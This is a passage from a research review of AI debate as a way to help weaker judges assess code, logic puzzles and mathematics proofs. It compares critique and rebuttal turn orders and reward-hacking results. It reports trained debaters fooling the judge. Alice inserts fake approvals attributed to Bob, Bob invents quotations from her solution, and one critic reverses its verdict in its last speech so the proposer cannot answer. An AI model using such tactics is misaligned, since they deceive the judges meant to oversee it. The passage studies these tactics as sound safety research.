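Carro and colleagues (2026) made a second version of each simultaneous debate with the order of the arguments swapped, producing 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims. Each person judged only one debate, so the swap balanced the order across the judges as a group but did not correct any individual's bias. A panel could go further by giving each version to half of its members and pooling their votes.

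Simultaneous speeches remove both the second speaker's extra rebuttal and its last word, but a different format could remove only the last word. In a three-round debate, the debaters could take turns for two rounds and then write their final speeches at the same time. The second speaker would still have three chances to rebut and its opponent two, as in a fully sequential debate. It would lose only the chance to answer its opponent's final speech. Since neither final speech responds to the other, the judge could read them in either order, which would help show how much its verdict depends on what it reads last.

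Both final speeches would then go unanswered, so a liar could still save a new falsehood for the end. Liu and colleagues' debates had a rule that limits this. In the last stage, debaters could reinterpret evidence already presented but could not introduce new evidence. In the ferry dispute, such a rule would stop the liar from first bringing up the slow clock in its final speech. It would also stop a truth-teller from producing the ramp entry that late, even if the entry were the only good answer to something the liar had just said. A judge that cannot tell a new claim from a new interpretation of an old one would need help enforcing the rule.

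## Critiques and rebuttals on code, logic and mathematics

Two studies from 2026 examined which speeches the judge needs, something that comparing turn orders does not show. Both started with a finished solution, such as a program or a proof, and added speeches in stages, first a critique and then rebuttals. Neither trained the models. Elasky and colleagues measured how well a weaker judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and found that the critique helped some judges a great deal but the later speeches added almost nothing. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a judge's scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Rebuttals led to better choices on two kinds of task and worse ones on a third.

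### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Their blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds more than 700 competition mathematics problems. The judge sees the full problem and solution, so it could in principle check everything, unlike a judge in a debate about a story it cannot read.

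The proposer and critic are copies of the same model, and the judge is a weaker model from the same family. The critic, which is not assigned a side, reads the solution and explains whether it is correct. The proposer and critic then give simultaneous speeches for two rounds. For the programming problems, the critic is told that both debaters can win together, and that it loses if it attacks a solution the judge finds correct.

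Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study with student debaters, objected in a comment on the post that this was less a debate than a "scaffolded grader". The authors agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results therefore show how much a judge can gain from a critic trying to be right, which may be more than it would gain from one trying only to win.

Elasky and colleagues tested the judge in four conditions to find out which speeches mattered. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence of it (a form of consultancy), the solution with the critic's first message (which they call opening-only debate), or the full debate.

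Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so the main measure is macro-F1, which gives a judge less credit than accuracy does for approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is 2*h*/(2*h* + *e*), where *h* is the number of solutions that rightly received that verdict and *e* is the judge's total number of mistakes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The two judges in the earlier example were each 75% accurate. The one that accepts every solution has an F1 of 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.43. The more discerning judge has a macro-F1 of 0.69.

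Michael also objected that macro-F1 favours any format in which the judge splits its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. This effect was small for the larger Qwen models on code. Judges guessing at random, but approving as often as the real ones did, would have scored only about one point higher with debate than with consultancy, whereas the actual gap was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points.

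### What the judge gained from each addition

The table gives the judge's macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
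| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and logic, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairings (the larger Qwen models, Gemini and Opus). The two logic pairings had only 120 puzzles, so their intervals are wide (6 to 23 points for Gemini, 6 to 26 for Opus), but all three intervals exclude zero. The other two pairings showed no detectable gain, and their intervals rule out a benefit of more than about three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving incorrect solutions.

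Debate's results in mathematics look less favourable when compared with giving the judge the solution alone. The proposer's defence lowered all three judges' scores by 7 to 11 points, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from avoiding that loss. The larger Qwen judge scored 15.5 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but only 4.9 points higher than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge also scored higher with debate than with consultancy, but no higher than with the solution alone.

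Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. The later speeches raised the judge's score in four of the eight rows and lowered it in the other four, and the average change was a loss of half a point. In the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without those speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For the larger Qwen models on code, the later speeches nearly doubled the text the models had to process, from about 31,000 tokens per problem to 60,000. The lack of improvement is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that three rounds were no better than one.

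Judges may still benefit when one debater can respond to the other. The critic's first message is already a reply to the solution, so the experiment compares one informed reply with the same reply followed by two simultaneous rounds, and it found that the extra rounds weren't needed.

### When a critique is worth having

Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They compared the macro-F1 of the critic's own decisions with that of a judge who saw only the solution. By their counts of the critics' right and wrong decisions, the critic was 12 to 20 points ahead in the three pairings where debate helped on code and logic. The smaller Qwen critic was less than a point ahead of its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was about six points behind.

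All five critics were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but two of them did not help their judges, so this advantage alone does not ensure that a critic helps.

The judge also has to check what the critic tells it. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the lower limit was wrong, the judge tested a new case and rejected the program.

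By contrast, the gpt-oss judge tended to do less of its own checking when there was a critic. It had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the debaters had said. Another language model labelled the transcripts to produce these figures, and nobody has yet compared its labels with a person's.

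Even the more careful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. Their scores were within about three points of the critic's, and the blog post suggests that much of their judging was "rubber stamping". On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The problems that fooled the critic were probably harder for the judge too, so deference doesn't explain all of that drop.

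A better judge gains less from a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy on code shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Both judges scored about 84 with debate, but the larger one did much better with consultancy. Giving the original judge a shorter prompt also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points.

The two conditions are hard to separate with only five pairings on code and logic. Both held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so we can't tell whether a judge that checks its critic would benefit from a critic no better than itself. The critics that helped also came from generally more capable models.

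An earlier study by the same lead authors, Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026), found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one coding experiment with two proposers, the judge approved incorrect solutions 90% of the time after a debate, but only 30% of the time when it saw the solutions without speeches. They suggested that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge assumes one of them must be right. The later paper instead attributes this to errors in the benchmark, where automated review found problems with 57% of the tasks. Some tests rejected programs that did exactly what the instructions asked, so a judge that approved them appeared to be wrong. Faulty tests could explain much of the 90% figure, but not why speeches also failed to help on ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solution either matches the grid or doesn't. The judges in the earlier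 study were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, which may have been too weak to use the arguments.

### What a rebuttal can correct, and what it can spoil

As in the ferry dispute, a proposer's rebuttal can expose a false criticism or persuade the judge to reject a true one. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often and in what way the critic is wrong.

In Elasky and colleagues' study, critics seldom attacked correct solutions, doing so in less than 2% of the logic puzzles and 3% to 11% of the programming problems. More often, they missed an error and endorsed an incorrect solution, in 7% to 20% of cases. A rebuttal is of little use in those cases because the proposer and critic already agree.

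Qwen3-4B was the only judge on code and logic that often changed its verdict after reading the later speeches. Of its 988 verdicts on programs, it switched 104 from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection. The error rates before and after show that about half of the net 76 extra approvals went to correct programs and half to incorrect ones. There were almost twice as many correct programs, so the approval rate rose by about 6 percentage points for correct programs but by 11 for incorrect ones. In reinforcement learning with the same turn patterns, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped more when the judge was weaker, but Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the five judges here, became more lenient without becoming more accurate.

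A true rebuttal may not settle the matter either. In one debate about a correct program, the critic traced the code by hand but left out the step that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, so it got the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated its faulty trace. In a debate about a correct grid, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 and stuck to its claim even after the proposer quoted the row. A judge that cannot run the program, or does not look at the grid, can only choose between two conflicting accounts.

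Later speeches can also contain a decisive point that the judge dismisses. One program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct answer was 1. The critic raised this case in its last speech, although it misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

### Choosing among solutions with nested best-of-N

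Arcadia Alignment wanted to know whether a proposer trained to win such debates would learn to write correct solutions or merely convincing ones. The group used best-of-N selection to imitate the pressure of training, applying it to whole solutions, whereas Khan and colleagues had used it to select speeches. The method is nested because the critic's output and the proposer's rebuttal can be selected in the same way.

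Suppose a model writes two solutions, A and B, two critiques of each solution, and two rebuttals to each critique. The judge reads every combination and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 1, then either rebuttal | Critique 2, then either rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 or 0.70 | 0.75 or 0.55 |
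| B (incorrect) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 or 0.35 | 0.50 or 0.30 |

With no critique, the judge prefers B, the wrong solution, so B is selected. If the critic chooses a critique of each solution at random, A's score averages 0.45 and B's 0.35, so A is selected. An optimised critic instead chooses the critique that lowers each solution's score the most. The second critique of A is false but persuasive, so A's score drops to 0.20 while B's drops only to 0.30, and B is selected again.

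With rebuttals, the calculation starts from the end of the debate. The proposer chooses the better rebuttal to each critique, which leaves A with 0.80 or 0.75 and B with 0.45 or 0.50. Anticipating these rebuttals, the critic chooses the critique that leaves the lower score, so A ends with 0.75 and B with 0.45. A wins because its rebuttal exposed the false criticism. B could have won only by persuading the judge to dismiss both true criticisms, since the critic would have used whichever one B could not answer.

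The real experiment used 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and cost about $500 per question. The group calculated how likely each solution was to win a best-of-*n* contest instead of always taking the top one. A solution ranked *r*th from the bottom in a pool of *N* wins with probability (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. The first term is the chance that none of *n* random draws outranks it, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The top solution of 50 therefore has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The main outcome is the proposer's accuracy, which is the sum of these probabilities for the correct solutions.

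### Rebuttals helped on two tasks and hurt on the third

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single "yes" or "no". The tasks were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F-Lean, which the proposer had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

On LiveCodeBench without a critic, stronger selection made the judge approve more programs, but fewer of the selected programs were correct. This is judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Adding a critic lowered the approval rate and raised accuracy. A critic also reduced judge hacking on miniF2F-Lean. On ARC-AGI-1, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

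A rebuttal improved accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On miniF2F-Lean, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, which is consistent with rebuttals persuading the judge to accept invalid proofs. A likely reason is that the judge could not run the proof. If a critic correctly said that a cited lemma did not exist, the proposer, which was instructed not to concede, could insist that it did.

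The extra turns also gave the models more text to work with, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer could think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking helped more on miniF2F-Lean.

Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to average accuracy. A follow-up comment on the group's post compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, because a single score is noisy. Picking the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except on LiveCodeBench when the proposer also had a rebuttal, and even there the confidence intervals are too wide to show whether optimising the critic helped. A false criticism does less harm in an average than when the critic can single it out, as in the invented example,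 and a rebuttal lets the proposer answer it.

A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench programming questions, mostly by finding an input on which the program failed. On a question where no critic could find such an input, optimising the critic reduced accuracy.

In one published example, the critic correctly rejects a formula but miscalculates the right answer. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The proposer's program used a formula guessed from a single sample, which gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and conceded that the formula matched, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the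 walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and, on average, four more to reach the second. A proposer could therefore truthfully rebut the strong critique's arithmetic while defending an incorrect program.

These results all come from 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench. The group chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Another 30 questions, chosen at random from those the model neither always solved nor always failed, gave broadly similar results, as did other debaters and judges. The group did not test different debater prompts, and it switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Without that reasoning, critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust the real one too.

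### Why the two studies can disagree

Macro-F1 measures whether the judge labels each solution correctly, whereas selection depends on how it ranks solutions to the same problem. A judge that gives every correct solution 0.95 and every incorrect one 0.90 approves everything, so its macro-F1 is poor, but it always picks a correct solution if there is one. A judge can also label accurately but select badly. If each incorrect solution has a 5% chance of completely fooling the judge, it labels incorrect solutions with 95% accuracy, yet among ten incorrect solutions there is a 40% chance that at least one fools it, and selection will favour that one. A rebuttal that changes only a few verdicts could therefore greatly affect selection if those verdicts concern the highest-scoring solutions.

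The studies also differed in whether the critic could concede. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every solution, so every correct solution attracted false criticism that a rebuttal could expose. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a solution, and usually did when it was correct, so there was much less false criticism to rebut.

The turn order also differed. Arcadia Alignment's proposer answered the critique and spoke last. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, both sides kept speaking, and the judge always read the critic's speech last. An experimenter could isolate the value of a rebuttal by giving both kinds of critic the same solutions, adding a single reply from the proposer, and measuring both the judge's labels and the solutions selected.

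## Training debaters with and without a rebuttal turn

None of the models in those experiments had been trained to win debates. Training could change how useful a critique or a rebuttal is, because a model that has argued before the same judge thousands of times may have learned what misleads that judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a single model by reinforcement learning under three turn patterns: a solution only (A), a solution and a critique (AB), and a solution, a critique and a rebuttal (ABA). In their setup, Alice solves a mathematics problem however she likes, and Bob criticises her solution. Arnesen and colleagues had trained debaters earlier, but on reading questions with assigned answers.

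In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues explain that they want a model that gives good solutions, so after training they keep only Alice's first speech. The critique and rebuttal are meant to make the reward for that speech more accurate. The main outcome is therefore how often Alice's solutions end in the right answer, and the judge's accuracy matters as a means of improving it.

### The training set-up

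Alice and Bob are the same model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Training never updates the judge, so the debaters can exploit any weakness it starts with throughout training. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems, which are held out from training. The debating model starts slightly below that but soon overtakes the judge.

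The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and all have known answers. Kenton and colleagues use these answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where the answers also determine the reward.

In the other runs, Alice's reward is *r*, the share of eight verdicts in which the judge finds her final answer right, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. Bob therefore loses by agreeing with a correct solution, unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, who could win together with the proposer.

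Both players can reason before they speak, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Bob can work through the whole problem this way, but he has only 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, to convince the judge. The same limit applies to Alice's rebuttal but not to her solution. A player who exceeds it loses reward in proportion to the excess.

For each problem, the procedure randomly picks one of the three speeches in an ABA debate to train. The model writes any earlier speeches once, then writes several versions of the chosen speech and continues each debate to its end. Training then makes the higher-reward versions more likely. When the chosen speech is the solution, its reward reflects Bob's attack and Alice's reply, so Alice can learn to write solutions that hold up after both. But only a third of the training under ABA goes to the solution, compared with half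 under AB and all under A.

### Telling learning from judge hacking

If Alice's reward rises, she may be getting better at mathematics or better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of incorrect solutions it approves. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

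The invented figures below are for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, with one verdict on each.

| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Incorrect solutions approved | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by Alice | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Fooled by Bob | 40 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

MCC falls when either player fools the judge, and Alice's reward shows which one is doing it. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. But MCC can also fall because the model has improved at mathematics, since it stops making obvious mistakes and the subtle ones that remain are harder to judge. The evidence of reward hacking is much stronger when Alice's reward rises while her accuracy falls.

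### What the critique achieved

Under A, Alice's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined as the judge's MCC fell, while her reward kept going up. Under AB, MCC stayed stable for much longer and her accuracy remained near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge reads the solution and critique (AB) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
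| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on the true answers gives an approximate ceiling. The unrounded scores are 72.63% for A, 74.74% for AB and 77.30% for training on the true answers. AB therefore beats A by 2.11 percentage points, and the ceiling beats A by 4.67. The ratio of 2.11 to 4.67 is the 45% of the gap that Kenton and colleagues say debate recovers.

The 45% is a rough estimate because it is a ratio of two small differences and the ceiling comes from a single run. If AB's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

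They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. Someone training a model on questions without known answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training there. Under A, training for too long makes the model worse, and the reward does not show the decline.

Part of that stability could come from gentler training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Half of each batch also went to Bob, so at any step Alice had trained much less under AB than under A and had less opportunity to discover how to fool the judge. The three runs of A differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how long A would have stayed stable under the same gentle training.

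AB training seems to have converged rather than simply needing more time. The players' win rates against each other could not show this, because they stay the same when both players improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore set each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, roughly when Alice's accuracy also levelled off.

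### Where the rebuttal helped

With the standard judge, ABA had no advantage over AB. Kenton and colleagues tested this only in preliminary runs. They explain that the judge's performance already held up under AB, so a rebuttal had little to fix.

One of their published debates shows why, since a rebuttal would have given the judge a calculation it did anyway. Alice correctly solves a problem about a geometric sequence, and Bob claims she mishandled the case in which the first term is zero. The judge works through that case itself and gets the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which do not form a geometric sequence. It concludes that Alice was right to exclude the case and rules for her.

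Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and asking it to answer in fewer than 50 words, so it had little chance of solving the problems on its own. The turn pattern now made a difference to MCC, which was most stable under ABA, less stable under AB and least stable under A. Alice's validation accuracy followed the same order.

The rebuttal partly made up for the judge's weakness. With ABA, the weakened judge produced nearly the same validation accuracy as the standard judge with AB. Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level of MCC for keeping Alice accurate over a long run. They plot these results without stating peak accuracies for the weakened judge, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

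The ranking also suggests that the rebuttals helped correct solutions more than incorrect ones. Suppose that under AB Alice wins 50% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong. If a rebuttal raised both figures by 25 points, she would win more often, but being right would still raise her win rate by only 10 points. If it raised them to 75% and 45%, being right would raise her win rate by 30 points, giving her a stronger reason to solve the problem correctly.

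However, part of the benefit may come from Alice having the last word under ABA. Adding a fourth speech, so that Bob again has the last word, would show whether the benefit remains.

### What the players learned to say

Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments that seemed to come from Bob or the judge, approving of her work. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's visible assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

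In one example, Alice has to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. She assumes letter 9 is always typed first and gets 128, but the correct answer is 704. Her solution then includes a passage in which "Bob" checks each step and finds no flaw, although no Bob took part in that debate. The judge repeats her reasoning and approves it.

This behaviour did not appear under AB with the standard judge. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had actually skipped, which convinced the judge. In a published debate about minimising an expression, he correctly objected that her minimum relied on a value the variables could never produce. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won him a majority of the eight verdicts.

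The instructions to Bob had little lasting effect. One prompt told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did under either prompt, because conceding reduced his reward.

With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all his valid points were about her copying errors. The judge could have checked the quotations against her solution, but it was easily swayed. The certified quotations in Michael and colleagues' debates would have prevented Bob from making up quotations.

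Bob behaved much the same under ABA as under AB, and was no more honest. Alice used her rebuttal to respond in the same style, with bold type, capitals and accusations against him. Even so, the judge went back to discussing mathematical details, and its verdicts improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but admit that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

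The improvement may have come about because Alice's rebuttals exposed Bob's false claims, or because her forceful assertions offset his and left the judge to look at the solution itself. The second effect would still be useful in training, but it gives less reason to expect rebuttal to work when the judge cannot assess the solution at all.

The one ABA debate that Kenton and colleagues publish doesn't settle the question. Alice's answer, 529, is correct. Bob names no error and only asks the judge to check her calculation of a derivative carefully. Alice replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and calls his critique baseless. The judge rules for her in four sentences, one of which dismisses Bob's critique. Bob had made no specific false claim, so Alice had little to rebut, and the judge might well have ruled the same way without her reply.

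A more informative test would replace her rebuttal with a general protest that Bob was lying, written without seeing his critique. If the judge did just as well with the protest, the content of her rebuttal would not be what helped.

Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept some dishonesty from Bob. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and point out that only Alice's solution is kept after training. But Bob and Alice share the same weights, so rewarding Bob for inventing quotations also changes Alice, and discarding his speeches does not undo that training. Kenton and colleagues say the main purpose of debate is to keep models from learning bad habits that spread beyond the task on which they were rewarded, so it would be worth checking whether Bob's habits spread to Alice. They leave the effect of debate training on deception to future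 work.

### Why critiques need a word limit

Without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. A likely reason is that her reward was close to zero whether she was right or wrong, so she could not learn the difference from it.

The blog post attributes Bob's advantage to the turn order. He reads Alice's solution before writing and can adapt his critique to it, while she has to prepare for anything he might say. This can only be part of the explanation, because Bob also reads the solution first when he has 100 words, and he does not dominate then. He seems to need both the second turn and a longer critique to overwhelm this judge.

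Accuracy was similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, though at 150 Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues expect that without a restriction of this kind, training by debate will lead to judge hacking by default.

The restriction also limits honest criticism. A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Even a clear explanation may not be enough, because the judge has to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. If Bob proves that one step is wrong, her answer could still be right by luck. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, and Bob has no room to give a full solution.

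A separate experiment suggests that Bob has more trouble persuading the judge than finding errors. Kenton and colleagues stopped training Alice and rewarded Bob according to the true answers. Bob learned to label her solutions as correct or incorrect well when that was his only task, but he improved slowly when he had to bring the judge to the true verdict. The researchers think the judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

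Other ways of restraining the critic did not help. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did about as well as A or worse, as did runs with an outside critic that never trained. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that optimising the critic added almost nothing. However, best-of-N selection can only choose among critiques a model already writes, while training can produce new ones.

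### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose proposer also became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on competition problems from MATH, an older and easier dataset. They used two turn orders, AB and ABAB, so the critic spoke last in both.

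With a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, both patterns led to more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, all the methods gave similar accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

In the four-speech debates, the weaker judge's verdicts matched the truth far less often after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge had begun to reject correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. It had also learned to say in its first speech that the solution seemed correct, then call it incorrect in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer.

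This is the clearest case of a debater learning to exploit the last word. The proposer had a rebuttal, but the critic gave it nothing to rebut. The same trick would fail in an ABA debate because the proposer can answer the critic's only speech, although the proposer can then exploit the last word itself.

The proposer can keep improving under such a harsh judge as long as correct solutions receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. If the judge approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a correct solution receives four times as much reward on average. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told Bob to mislead a weakened judge. Bob invented errors and the judge believed him, which lowered the judge's MCC, but Alice's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

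Kenton and colleagues suggest that their own judge held up better because of the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions correctly before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues' model still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

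The share of solutions that are correct could well matter. If 95% are correct, a critic has a real error to report in only one debate out of 20 and can win the others only by bluffing. If 70% are correct, it has a real error to report in six out of 20.

But the critic can take over on harder problems too, as Bob did in the Google DeepMind runs without a word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per speech, several times more than Bob's 150 words, so longer critiques could explain the difference just as well as easier problems. The strength of the judge could also explain it, since Bob's bluffing under AB with the weakened judge looked much like the behaviour of Wells and colleagues' critic. Training on the harder problems with ABAB debates, with and without a word limit, would help to separate these explanations.

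### What neither study compared

All of these turn patterns are sequential. Neither study trained debaters with simultaneous speeches after the first critique, the format Elasky and colleagues used. Wells and colleagues suggest that simultaneous final statements might remedy the critic's advantage from speaking last, but they have not tested this.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to simultaneous speech in an experiment without critics. The judge saw two independently written solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. This resembles a one-round simultaneous debate, except that both solutions could give the same answer. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make an incorrect one less convincing.

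The model learned to hack the judge faster than under A, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. In this preliminary test, competition between two solutions did not protect the judge when neither side could point out the other's mistakes. It remains untested whether simultaneous rebuttals would have protected the judge.
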